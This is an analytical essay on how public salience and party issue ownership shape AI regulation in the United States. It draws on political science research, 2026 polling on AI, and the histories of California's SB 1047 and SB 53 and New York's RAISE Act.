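A lawmaker who receives 90 letters about frontier AI has to guess what would happen if she ignored them. If few other voters are following the issue, she can probably vote as she likes and keep her seat, but the companies and trade associations that follow it will notice her vote. Political scientists often explain salience's effect on policy this way, and much research supports them. But the research also suggests that salience helps majorities less than campaigners might hope.

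### What politicians expect voters to notice

Suppose a legislator would lose 2 points of the vote if everyone in her district learned that she had opposed a popular limit on AI, but would gain 0.5 points from an industry group's help if she opposed it. If only 5% of voters would find out, she loses 0.1 points by opposing the limit, so she is better off siding with the industry. If half would find out, she loses a full point and is better off supporting the limit, even though public opinion about the limit is the same in both cases.

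The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in 1990 that legislators worry about voters who might start paying attention to an issue, as well as those who already do, because a rival can find an obscure vote and put it in a campaign advertisement. An issue that hardly anyone names in polls can therefore still restrain politicians, as long as someone is ready to publicise what they did.

Salience also affects how well politicians know what voters want. In 2018 David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that American state politicians considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Politicians seem to judge public opinion better on issues voters care about, perhaps because they hear from those voters more often.

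### Widening the conflict

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight with a crowd watching. The crowd far outnumbers the fighters and rarely splits evenly between them, so the result depends on who joins in. This gives the losing side a reason to draw in bystanders, for example by taking a quarrel with an employer to the newspapers or Congress, and the winning side a reason to keep the dispute private.

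On this account, AI risk campaigners should want more people to follow the dispute because they are losing it while few do. But Schattschneider also warned that the people who start a fight can lose control of it once others join. The picture-book illustrators and data centre opponents at the London protest had their own reasons for being there, and if there were enough of them, they could decide what the protest was about.

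### Culpepper's quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* examines how policy is made when voters pay little attention, by comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, someone buys a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them, so managers care a great deal about the rules, while most voters have never thought about them. According to a review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), the managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. Which party was in government didn't explain the outcomes.

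Managers won partly through lobbying and partly because legislators and journalists deferred to their expertise. They also sat on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee, chaired by a former chief executive, drew up a voluntary corporate governance code. Share-issuing companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange had representatives on the committee, but unions did not. Dutch companies essentially ignored the code's 40 recommendations.

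Scholars of corporate finance treat the Peters Committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper points out that it let managers keep their takeover defences, which was what they wanted most. A voluntary code on AI safety could succeed in the same way for AI companies, by making a law seem unnecessary.

These advantages shrink when voters become interested. Politicians see something to gain from the issue, and journalists have a reason to learn the technical details. Culpepper contrasts takeover law with executive pay, which is much easier to get angry about. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his rule that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

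Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, points out that Denmark's dominant unions also do well in quiet politics, so the advantage belongs to well-organised insiders in general. Business can win in public too. When Swiss campaigners proposed an inheritance tax, business associations united against it and argued that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press took up this argument, which helped turn voters against the tax. But Swiss business lost on immigration and executive pay.

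Governments may also punish some firms and protect others. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary heavily taxed foreign banks but kept its arrangements with German carmakers, which were central to the country's growth. A government that depended on AI companies for growth might protect them even if the public were angry at them.

Culpepper's cases can't show how much of the difference came from salience. Issues that become salient are often easy to understand and have a clear villain, and both traits would hurt business even without the added attention. Takeover law might have stayed friendly to managers even if voters had read about it every week.

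### How often policy matches public opinion

Some researchers compare polls with policies across many issues. In a 2003 review of published studies, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests and had a substantial effect in at least a third. Opinion had more influence on policy when an issue was salient. Its influence remained strong even after researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites.

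Burstein thought these findings generalised only to a limited extent, and in 2006 he argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers mostly study issues the public already cares about. Barabas (2016) found that the results depend on whether researchers start from opinion surveys and look for policies, or start from the national legislative agenda and look for surveys. Pollsters often haven't asked about the options legislators are considering, and a technical standard for testing AI models is the kind of option they would leave out.

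Studies of change over time also suggest that salience matters. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared American public opinion with policy from 1935 to 1979 and found that policy tended to follow changes in opinion, especially large, stable changes on salient issues. They also found that opinion affected policy more than the reverse, but cautioned against concluding that American government is responsive in general.

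In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each American state, on issues including abortion, education and health care. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. The invented figures below show how both findings can be true.

| Support for a policy | States that adopt it | States where policy matches the majority |
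|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | 90% |
| 55% | 25% | 25% |
| 65% | 40% | 40% |
| 75% | 55% | 55% |

In this example, policy responds strongly to opinion, with ten more percentage points of support making a state 15 points more likely to adopt the policy. Yet policy matches the majority only 52.5% of the time on average, because a bare majority is usually too small to change the law. Even a policy with 75% support fails in almost half the states. The 70 or 80% support for AI rules that campaigners quote from polls is therefore a real advantage, but often not enough to get a policy adopted.

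Lax and Phillips found that state policy was more likely to match majority opinion on salient issues. Salience was among the strongest influences they tested, along with term limits and how professional a state's legislature was. However, they compared different issues, and salient issues may differ from the rest in other ways. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* instead followed seven health and immigration policies from 2008 to 2014. As salience rose, the mismatch between policy and majority opinion shrank somewhat, and states were more likely to move towards public opinion when the majority was large. Congress passed a major health care law during that period, so salience may not explain all of the change.

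Majorities still lose on many issues that voters have noticed. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* looked at ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if policies were chosen at random. Individual legislators do somewhat better, voting with the majority in their districts 66% of the time (Matsusaka 2025). Policies may match less often partly because a bill has to get past committees, two chambers in most legislatures, and a governor or president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages.

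### Whether organised money wins anyway

Some well-known research suggests that ordinary voters' opinions hardly affect policy, in which case making voters care more about AI would achieve little. Martin Gilens collected polls on 1,779 proposed American policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. When rich and poor people disagreed, policy seemed to follow the rich and to be almost unrelated to what poor or middle-income people wanted.

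Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this result comes from the way Gilens selected the data. To tell the rich and the poor apart, Gilens kept only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. That left one set of policies that the rich liked more than the poor did and another that they liked less. Within each set, a policy's chances can improve as support among the poor rises, but this pattern can disappear when the sets are combined, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

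Enns thinks the superrich probably have too much influence. Gilens's data can't settle that, because his "affluent" group had family incomes of about $155,000 in 2022 dollars. But when Enns analysed the public as a whole, he found that policy change still followed its preferences after accounting for the positions of organised business and mass-membership groups.

If Enns is right, public support still matters when AI companies are opposed. He also cites Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson's argument that politicians could keep ignoring a majority only if its members didn't realise it or didn't care enough to vote them out. On AI, low salience could cause both. The data come from questions that pollsters chose to ask, though, so they may be less informative about issues as obscure as model testing.

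### Which comes first

If issues become salient because politicians are already fighting over them, high salience could be a sign that policy was about to change anyway. *Who Leads?* compared what members of Congress and members of the public discussed on social media. Changes in the public's attention predicted changes in what politicians discussed, and these effects were always larger than the effects of politicians on the public. When Democrats or Republicans in Congress increased their attention to an issue by 10 points, Republican supporters increased theirs by about 1 point over the next 15 days. When Republican supporters increased their attention by 10 points, both parties in Congress increased theirs by about 3 points.

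This is encouraging for campaigns that work through the public, but people who discuss politics online are unusually interested in it, and talking about an issue is much easier than legislating on it. Some large rises in salience have followed government decisions. Abortion became more prominent in the 2022 congressional elections after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it, and Europe became a leading concern in Britain only after David Cameron promised a referendum. A serious attempt to pass a strict AI law might raise the salience of AI more than any advertising campaign.

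### The thermostat

Campaigners who win a law may find that public demand for further action falls. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people compare the policy they have with the policy they want, as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. If *P\** is the level of policy the public prefers and *P* is the level it has, then

demand for more policy = *P\** − *P*

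The strictness of AI regulation could be scored from 0 to 100. If the public wants 60 and the current level is 20, demand for stricter rules is 40. If Congress then passes a law that raises the level to 50, demand drops to 10, even though nobody has become less worried about AI. A campaign for a worldwide halt, which might score 95, now has little public pressure behind it. It would have to persuade people to want stricter rules than they did before, or wait for an accident to have that effect.

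Wlezien tested the idea on American spending on defence and five social programmes. Public support for more spending dropped when spending rose and grew when it fell. *Representing Defense* found the same pattern for defence spending in five democracies. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien extended the test to 19 areas of spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. The public generally adjusted its demands as policy changed, and governments responded to the public. The strength of both effects varied between areas, partly with each area's salience.

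Voters can track budgets more easily than regulation. A voter who sees a president sign an AI bill on television may not know whether it requires anything difficult, so a weak law could satisfy the public almost as well as a strong one. The thermostatic response in public opinion can also help campaigners, because demand for regulation should rise if politicians visibly repeal AI rules.

The model describes how much more policy people want, not how highly they rank the issue. After Earth Day, the environment fell down Americans' list of problems, but few people thought the government had done enough. AI risk could also fall down the list after a campaign while people still want the government to do more.

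### Leicht's case against raising salience

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, thinks campaigners are wrong to want more salience. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), he argues that once a part of AI policy becomes prominent, the result depends on the public mood and has little to do with the policy's merits.

Leicht starts from the premise that AI's effects are hard to see. Its benefits spread through the economy as slightly higher productivity or faster drug discovery, and few people will give AI the credit. Individual job losses are much easier to see, and once people expect AI to take jobs, they will blame it for unemployment that has other causes. But some of the dangers he considers most pressing, such as AI's help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, may give little visible warning. Many of AI's critics also think it is a scam, which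 makes them unlikely allies for people who fear that it is too capable.

Politicians then attach AI to causes they already support. A critic of big corporations will present it as an issue of corporate power, and Leicht thinks this is largely why Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI safety. Whether voters respond will depend on how they feel about the economy or the tech industry at the time, so AI policy could become stricter because inflation has risen, or lose support because another issue suits politicians better.

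Leicht accepts that salience is useful for blocking policies. When Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, artists in Nashville and people who feared human extinction could oppose the ban together without agreeing on anything else. But supporters of a new law have to agree on what it should contain, and he thinks that coalition is already divided over what to ask for.

So he divides AI policy into two groups. The first covers measures that can't pass without public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose work, and issues that will become prominent whatever anyone does. For these, he thinks advocates should develop sensible proposals early and get them to the politicians most likely to need them. The second covers measures that do more harm than good if legislators get the details wrong, in which he includes international treaties and regulation of frontier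 AI. He wants advocates and industry to settle these while attention is low, and even suggests that both sides use their political spending to discourage politicians from raising such issues for a while.

The historical cases support parts of this argument. The American drug panic of the 1980s was as volatile as Leicht predicts, and it produced a hastily written law. But the oil spill law of 1990 suggests that a law can be carefully drafted even when salience is high, because Congress had 14 years of argument to draw on when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Leicht's advice to prepare proposals early fits both cases, but his advice to avoid attention fits the oil spill case poorly, since those 14 years of low public attention had produced no comprehensive law.

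He also concedes that his argument depends on how dangerous AI is. A campaigner who thinks a modest, well-written law would make AI reasonably safe should avoid risking that law. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely under any law that quiet negotiation could produce has less to lose, and might reasonably prefer a small chance of a halt.

### Who does well in a quiet negotiation

Culpepper found that business does best when the public pays little attention, which is the main evidence against settling frontier regulation quietly. AI companies know more about their own systems than any legislator does, and can pay for far more lobbyists than the groups that want to restrict them. A committee on AI testing standards would probably draw many of its experts from the industry, as the Peters Committee did.

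Leicht replies that advocates of AI regulation, unlike poor charities fighting the tobacco industry, have a growing, well-funded network with good connections in Washington. The Danish unions partly support him, since they show that an organised opponent of business can bargain effectively out of public view. But those unions represent large numbers of workers and have been part of Danish policymaking for generations. AI safety groups have donors and expertise, but no members to call out on strike if a negotiation fails.

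High salience wouldn't remove this problem. A legislature may pass an AI law while the public is watching and leave an agency to decide which models the law covers or what counts as a safety test. The companies' lawyers will still be involved at that stage, after most voters have stopped paying attention. Campaigners who rely on public pressure would need to keep some of it going until those decisions are made, or have their own specialists take part in them.

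### Why a company would compromise

Leicht himself raises the objection that AI companies won't agree to regulation unless the public forces them to. He calls raising salience a rational response to an industry that refuses every compromise. He answers that companies should fear the later consequences, because angry voters could produce a much worse law than the one on offer now.

Whether that fear is enough depends on how likely the worse law seems. Suppose a compromise would cost a company $1 billion, and a law passed in anger would cost it $5 billion. If compromising would prevent the harsher law, the company should do so only when it thinks that law would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of passing. Congressional staff who leave AI off their lists of important election issues would probably put the chance lower, as would a lobbyist who knows that most popular bills fail.

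This means Leicht's quiet negotiations depend partly on other people campaigning publicly. Reagan's offer to cancel American missiles in Europe, for example, was partly an attempt to undercut large protests. If every AI group took Leicht's advice, companies would have less reason to negotiate with any of them. He might answer that AI will become more salient regardless. In a later interview with him, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the host says AI's salience feels very different from six months earlier and mentions protests against data centres across the country. If so, companies already have something to fear, and advocates have less time left for quiet talks.

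Neither side has good evidence on how AI companies would behave. Culpepper notes that British banks stopped defending their common interests and each began fighting for its own once it was clear that the government would impose structural reforms. AI companies might split in the same way, but the banks did so only after they had lost the argument over whether there would be reforms.

### The cost of postponing public debate

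Leicht says he loses sleep over the democratic objection to his plan, which is that it asks people who already influence AI policy to delay everyone else's say in it. He responds that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems and can judge the results afterwards. He would like politicians to have at least until the next presidential election to produce something.

That defence is reasonable for laws that a later government can change. It is weaker if frontier AI is as dangerous as campaigners fear, since voters can't reverse a catastrophe at the next election. Voters may also struggle to judge their representatives' record if nobody has told them what those representatives were deciding. Culpepper argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, and that voters depend on the media to do so. Leicht's plan would deliberately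 weaken that connection between voters and governments for a few years.

It could also produce the kind of politics he wants to avoid. Enns argues that people who believe the government ignores them may participate less in politics and become more willing to support populist candidates. This is a general suggestion that no study has tested on AI. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and a voter who learned in 2028 that companies and advocacy groups had paid to keep AI out of an election would have a fair reason to distrust anything those groups and companies had agreed on.

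## Issue ownership and which party might take up AI

Leicht would like AI companies and advocates to keep frontier regulation out of elections, but they don't control what parties talk about. Parties mostly raise subjects they expect to win votes on. Political scientists say a party owns an issue when the party has a lasting reputation for caring about the issue or handling it best. Neither American party owns AI yet. A party that did would have a reason to keep AI in the news, but its opponents might then turn against whatever it proposed.

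### Why parties raise some issues and avoid others

Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie argued in 1983 that parties seldom debate the same question directly. A left-wing party talks about welfare and a right-wing party about crime, and each hopes that voters will have its subject in mind on election day. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study* (Petrocik, 1996) applied this idea to American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stressed different problems, and election results varied with the problems that concerned voters. In Petrocik's account, a party earns its reputation on an issue through a history of attention and initiative, which persuades voters that the party is more committed to solving the problem.

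A simple calculation shows when a party gains by raising an issue. Suppose people vote for the party they trust more on the issue they care about most. If a share *d* of voters stops caring most about some other issue and starts caring most about AI, then

change in a party's lead = *d* × (its lead on AI − its lead on the other issue)

In late September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked voters which party would do a better job on seven issues. Democrats led by 24 points on health care, 13 on AI and 3 on immigration. If 5% of voters switched their main issue from immigration to AI, the Democrats' overall lead would grow by 0.5 points, but if they switched from health care to AI, it would shrink by about 0.6. A Democratic strategist with money for one advertisement should therefore normally spend it on health care, even though the party leads on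 AI. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) found that, after the party won control of Congress in November, its leaders were 32 points ahead of President Trump on health care.

The calculation is crude, because people who care most about an issue may trust different parties from everyone else. The evidence for the theory is also mixed. *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere, 2015) reviewed the research and found that parties often talk about issues their opponents own, for example because an event forces every party to respond. Some studies found that ownership affects votes directly, while others found an effect only when the issue is salient.

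### Trust and association

A party can be the first one people think of on an issue without seeming especially good at dealing with it. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, measured this association separately from trust in a party's competence around Belgium's 2009 elections. They asked people which party they spontaneously thought of on an issue, whether or not they liked its position, and measured trust by asking how suitable each party was to deal with the issue, on a scale from 0 to 10.

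In a large online panel of Flemish voters, 95% associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59% gave the Greens the highest or joint-highest rating for competence. Competence ratings also correlated with how much people liked a party (0.68), because supporters tend to call their own party best at almost everything. Association hardly correlated with liking. Associating a party with an issue affected people's votes only if they considered the issue important, and usually by no more than a few percentage points.

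Pollsters have mostly asked Americans which party they trust or agree with on AI. Those questions don't show which party voters associate with AI, so they could miss an early sign that one party is becoming known for the issue. Such a reputation might be hard to dislodge. *Steal me if you can!* (Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave, 2015) reports an online experiment in Belgium in which a party couldn't take over an issue by campaigning on it if voters already associated that issue with another party. A single experiment can't show what years of campaigning would do, but this one suggests that a party could claim AI more easily now than after a rival has done so.

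### Issue entrepreneurs

When no party owns an issue, a politician or party may take it up, hoping to gain from it. Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt call this issue entrepreneurship, which they define as a party promoting an issue that others have largely ignored and taking a position far from the mainstream.

Hobolt and de Vries (2015), in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*, tested which parties become issue entrepreneurs, using experts' ratings of how parties in 14 western European countries treated European integration between 1984 and 2006. The most likely were parties doing badly in existing politics, because they had never governed, had lost votes at the last election, or were far from the average party on the left-right scale. These parties took up the issue only if they were united on it and their view was close to the average voter's. UKIP, which pushed Britain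 towards a referendum on leaving the EU, fits this description. In *When dimensions collide* (2012), De Vries and Hobolt also found that issue entrepreneurs did better in elections.

Large parties have more to lose from a new issue, because their voters and activists were drawn by positions on older issues, usually economic ones, and may disagree about the new one. A wedge issue is one that cuts across those older divisions and could split a party. *Exploiting the cracks* (van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt, 2014) gives the example of race in the Democratic Party of the early 1960s. President Kennedy tried to play it down, but pressure from the civil rights movement led the party to sponsor the Civil Rights Act, and the party's opponents could then win over many white southerners.

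A large party can copy a successful entrepreneur, but De Vries and Hobolt (2020) point out in *Challenger Parties and Populism* that this takes time. By then the entrepreneur may have won loyal voters and can call the large party a copycat.

American elections leave little room for new parties, so a politician who wants to make AI a political issue usually has to do it from inside one of the two large ones. She must win over colleagues who would prefer to talk about something else. According to Hobolt and de Vries, winning elections also makes a party more cautious, because it has done well on the existing issues. The Democrats had better reasons to take a risk on AI after losing the presidency in 2024 than they have now.

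### Which party people trust on AI

In July, Daniller and colleagues asked adults which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. On health care, the economy, and the environment and climate, only 24% to 28% chose neither.

Later polls asked which party people trusted or thought would do a better job. The table compares them with the Pew survey. The last column combines people who chose neither party, saw no difference or gave no opinion.

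| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | No party chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, late September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Much of the variation in the last column probably comes from how the polls worded their questions. Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer that they saw no difference between the parties, and people are more likely to give an answer that a pollster offers. But in Quinnipiac's poll too, the share without a preferred party was largest for AI, at 29%, compared with 22% for government corruption and between 9% and 14% for the other five issues. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 44% had no preferred party on AI, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and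 the economy.

It is harder to say which party is ahead on AI. Republicans led by two points in the New York Times/Siena poll, which was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue on which they led. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that Democrats were ahead by 7 points on the economy and immigration, and by 10 on the deficit. Republicans led on AI by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

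Two weeks later, Quinnipiac had the Democrats 13 points ahead. If each poll questioned about 1,000 voters, sampling error alone would rarely produce a 15-point difference between the two leads. Different wording might explain some of it. Voters may also have reacted to Trump, who spent part of September attacking people who warn of AI catastrophe. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage that month, and Navigator found a nine-point Democratic advantage in early October. The Republican lead was probably short-lived or limited to one poll.

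Even so, the Democratic lead may have little to do with AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats led by 12 points when voters said which party they wanted to control the House of Representatives. Their 13-point lead on AI is about what one would expect if people named the party they already preferred. By that standard, Democrats don't own AI as an issue, but they do own health care, where their 24-point lead is twice their general advantage.

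### Politicians who want the issue

The most prominent attempt to claim AI as an issue came from the left. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The bill's text, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would keep the ban in place until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" and explicitly ended the ban. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June.

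Sanders has warned about both job losses and extinction, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the data centre moratorium bill as an attempt to link data centres, the most visible part of AI in many communities, with the technology itself. The bill could therefore attract people who oppose noisy data centres as well as people who fear superintelligence. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) calls it a "reasonable pause" in AI development. The pause would be incomplete, since companies could keep training systems in their existing data centres or build new ones abroad.

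The proposal has not united Democrats. Daly (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Sanders told NOTUS that the party's leadership was not taking AI anywhere near seriously enough. In September, Rothschild described Democrats as talking up the urgency of AI without agreeing on what to do about it. Some have good reasons to hesitate, because data centres provide work for construction unions and tax revenue for local governments. Leicht calls the bill an ineffective version of a bad idea, and says even people who might support it now defend it mainly as a way to send a message.

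Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone furthest towards what AI risk campaigns want. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced AI systems for federal testing before release, including tests for loss of control. A month later they proposed banning AI companions for children. Hawley had attacked social media companies for years, so AI companies were a natural next target. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also called for limits on AI, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon has campaigned against the industry.

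Trump wants AI companies to develop the technology as fast as they can, and told them at a White House summit that they should "self-regulate", but Republican voters seem more cautious. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% put innovation first. While 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure.

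Democrats could therefore use AI as a wedge issue against Republicans, but the figures could change quickly if Republican voters learned more about Trump's position and adopted it. Neither party fully meets Hobolt and de Vries's conditions for taking up AI. Either would be close to the average voter if it backed safety rules, which most people support, but neither is united. Politicians who might speak up also face super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

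### How climate change became a Democratic issue

American climate politics shows what can happen when one party comes to own a campaign's issue. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Four years later he signed the United Nations' climate convention, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. Voters in the two parties also held similar views. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

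By 2008, 76% of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The gap was even larger when people set priorities. In an early 2020 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said dealing with climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

An early step in this separation came in autumn 1997, when President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore publicised the danger of global warming ahead of a climate conference in Kyoto. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the resulting debate. People had thought more about the issue, but national opinion had barely changed. Democrats had moved towards the administration's view, though, and the gap between the parties had widened. A campaign that makes an issue more salient can therefore gain attention without gaining support.

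Republican voters may have been reacting to Democrats as much as following their own leaders. In a 2021 article, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians' messages on climate were more common and more consistent than Republican ones. They concluded that hearing so much from Democrats had probably helped to make Republicans sceptical. Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* explained the science to millions of people, but he had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000.

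Gore was at most part of the reason the parties divided over climate policy. Fossil fuel companies had been paying for campaigns against climate policy since about 1990, and limits on emissions threatened jobs in states that Republicans represented. Climate policy also usually meant taxes or regulation, which Republicans tended to oppose anyway. The parties might well have divided even if Gore had stayed silent, though perhaps later or less completely. As late as 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed a limit on emissions.

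Democratic ownership of climate change brought results. The party kept working on the issue during years when few voters ranked it first, and in 2022 it passed the largest climate law in American history without a Republican vote in either chamber. In 2025, Republicans repealed many of the law's clean energy tax credits without a Democratic vote. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. According to Daniller and colleagues, 44% of Americans agree with the Democrats on environment and climate policy and 30% with the Republicans, but this advantage has not prevented Republicans from reversing climate policy after winning elections.

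### Signs of a similar division over AI

The parties are already further apart on the pace of AI than they were on global warming in the late 1990s. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. YouGov found that liberals have become more worried about extinction while conservatives have not, which resembles the early years of the climate split. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

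Other figures are less settled. Navigator found that Republicans went from being about evenly split on AI in September to viewing it favourably by 54% to 39% in October. Republicans had been just as favourable the previous December, so September may have been the exception, after several leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown. The rise may therefore not be due to Trump's summit, which took place between the two polls.

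Democrats and Republicans still differ more in how they feel about AI and its makers than in whether they want safety rules. Among the likely voters in *Trump and AI*, Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to put safety first. That gap is small for American politics, and campaigners have more to lose by widening it than they would if Republicans had already made up their minds.

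### What an owner would cost a campaign

Suppose that if neither party owns the issue, an AI law has a 5% chance of passing in each two-year Congress. If Democrats adopt the issue, the chance rises to 40% when they hold the presidency and both chambers, and falls to zero otherwise. If they have that control in one Congress out of four, the average chance is 10%, twice as high as before. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a campaign might reasonably want one party to own the issue, even if it loses the other party's support.

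The calculation changes if the law has to last. A safety agency could train inspectors and set standards before a hostile government weakened it, so even a few years of it might be useful. A halt to frontier development is more fragile, because companies could keep their staff and chips ready to resume work after the next election, and China would have little reason to honour an agreement it expected the next president to abandon.

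A treaty would be harder still, because it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and Clinton never asked it to approve the Kyoto Protocol. PauseAI and ControlAI both want international agreements, so they need Republican senators' votes more than a group seeking an ordinary law does.

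Republican support also matters sooner than that. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A Democratic campaign on AI could raise salience before the next presidential election and perhaps help elect a president who would sign a law. But any law passed while Trump is president would need his signature or many Republican votes.

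Campaigners can try to draw attention to AI risk without either party owning the issue by finding sponsors in both, as with Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. This usually means asking for less. A bill that both senators can defend to their own voters is unlikely to include Sanders's halt to data centres, and each party has less reason to talk about a success it must share.

The climate case suggests that the messenger matters most while people are still making up their minds. In the polling, 42% of Republicans weren't sure what they thought of Trump's AI policy. If the first politician they hear discuss it is Sanders, they may take AI safety for a left-wing cause. Hawley could make much the same case for testing without that disadvantage, but his party's president would probably be arguing the opposite.

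## Low salience or organised opposition: evidence from AI legislation

Since 2024, American politicians have passed, vetoed, weakened and blocked AI bills, which provides some direct evidence on why popular AI rules fail. If the main obstacle is low salience, popular bills should stall with little opposition because legislators have other priorities, and should advance once voters take notice. If it is organised opposition, popular bills should fail even when many people are paying attention.

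Low salience and organised opposition are hard to separate as explanations for a bill's failure, because lobbyists can offer a legislator less when few voters are watching. If half of her district would notice her vote against a popular bill, an industry group would have to offer her about ten times as much help to make up for the lost votes as it would if only 5% noticed. A bill that lobbyists kill in an obscure committee therefore fits both explanations. The two are easier to tell apart in cases where attention rose while the opposition stayed the same, or where the opposition eased while attention stayed low.

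Other obstacles would produce different patterns in which laws pass. If politicians fear falling behind China, or a governor fears losing AI companies to another state, we would expect laws that only require disclosure to pass and laws that could slow development to fail. If a hostile president is the obstacle, states should act while the federal government does nothing. And if supporters of regulation can't agree on what to ask for, they should be much better at blocking laws than at passing them.

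### California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newspapers covered the fight over it closely, and Hollywood actors signed a letter in its favour, but most Californians were far more worried about prices and housing. Poll results on the bill varied with the pollster. The AI Policy Institute found between 59% and 70% in favour across three polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after describing it as creating a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI.

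OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic won amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden a governor since around 1980.

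Legislators spent months on the bill, and it failed at Newsom's veto, the one stage where opponents needed to persuade only one person. Lack of interest among legislators therefore doesn't seem to explain its failure. Low salience may still have helped the opponents, since Newsom could be fairly sure that few voters would hold the veto against him. He may also have believed his stated reasons, which some AI researchers shared.

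A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator. New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the state senate. Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to decide, while technology trade groups lobbied her. She signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

| Bill | Main duties for developers of the largest models | Highest fine | Result |
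|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors, release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for repeat offences | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million | Law, 2025 |
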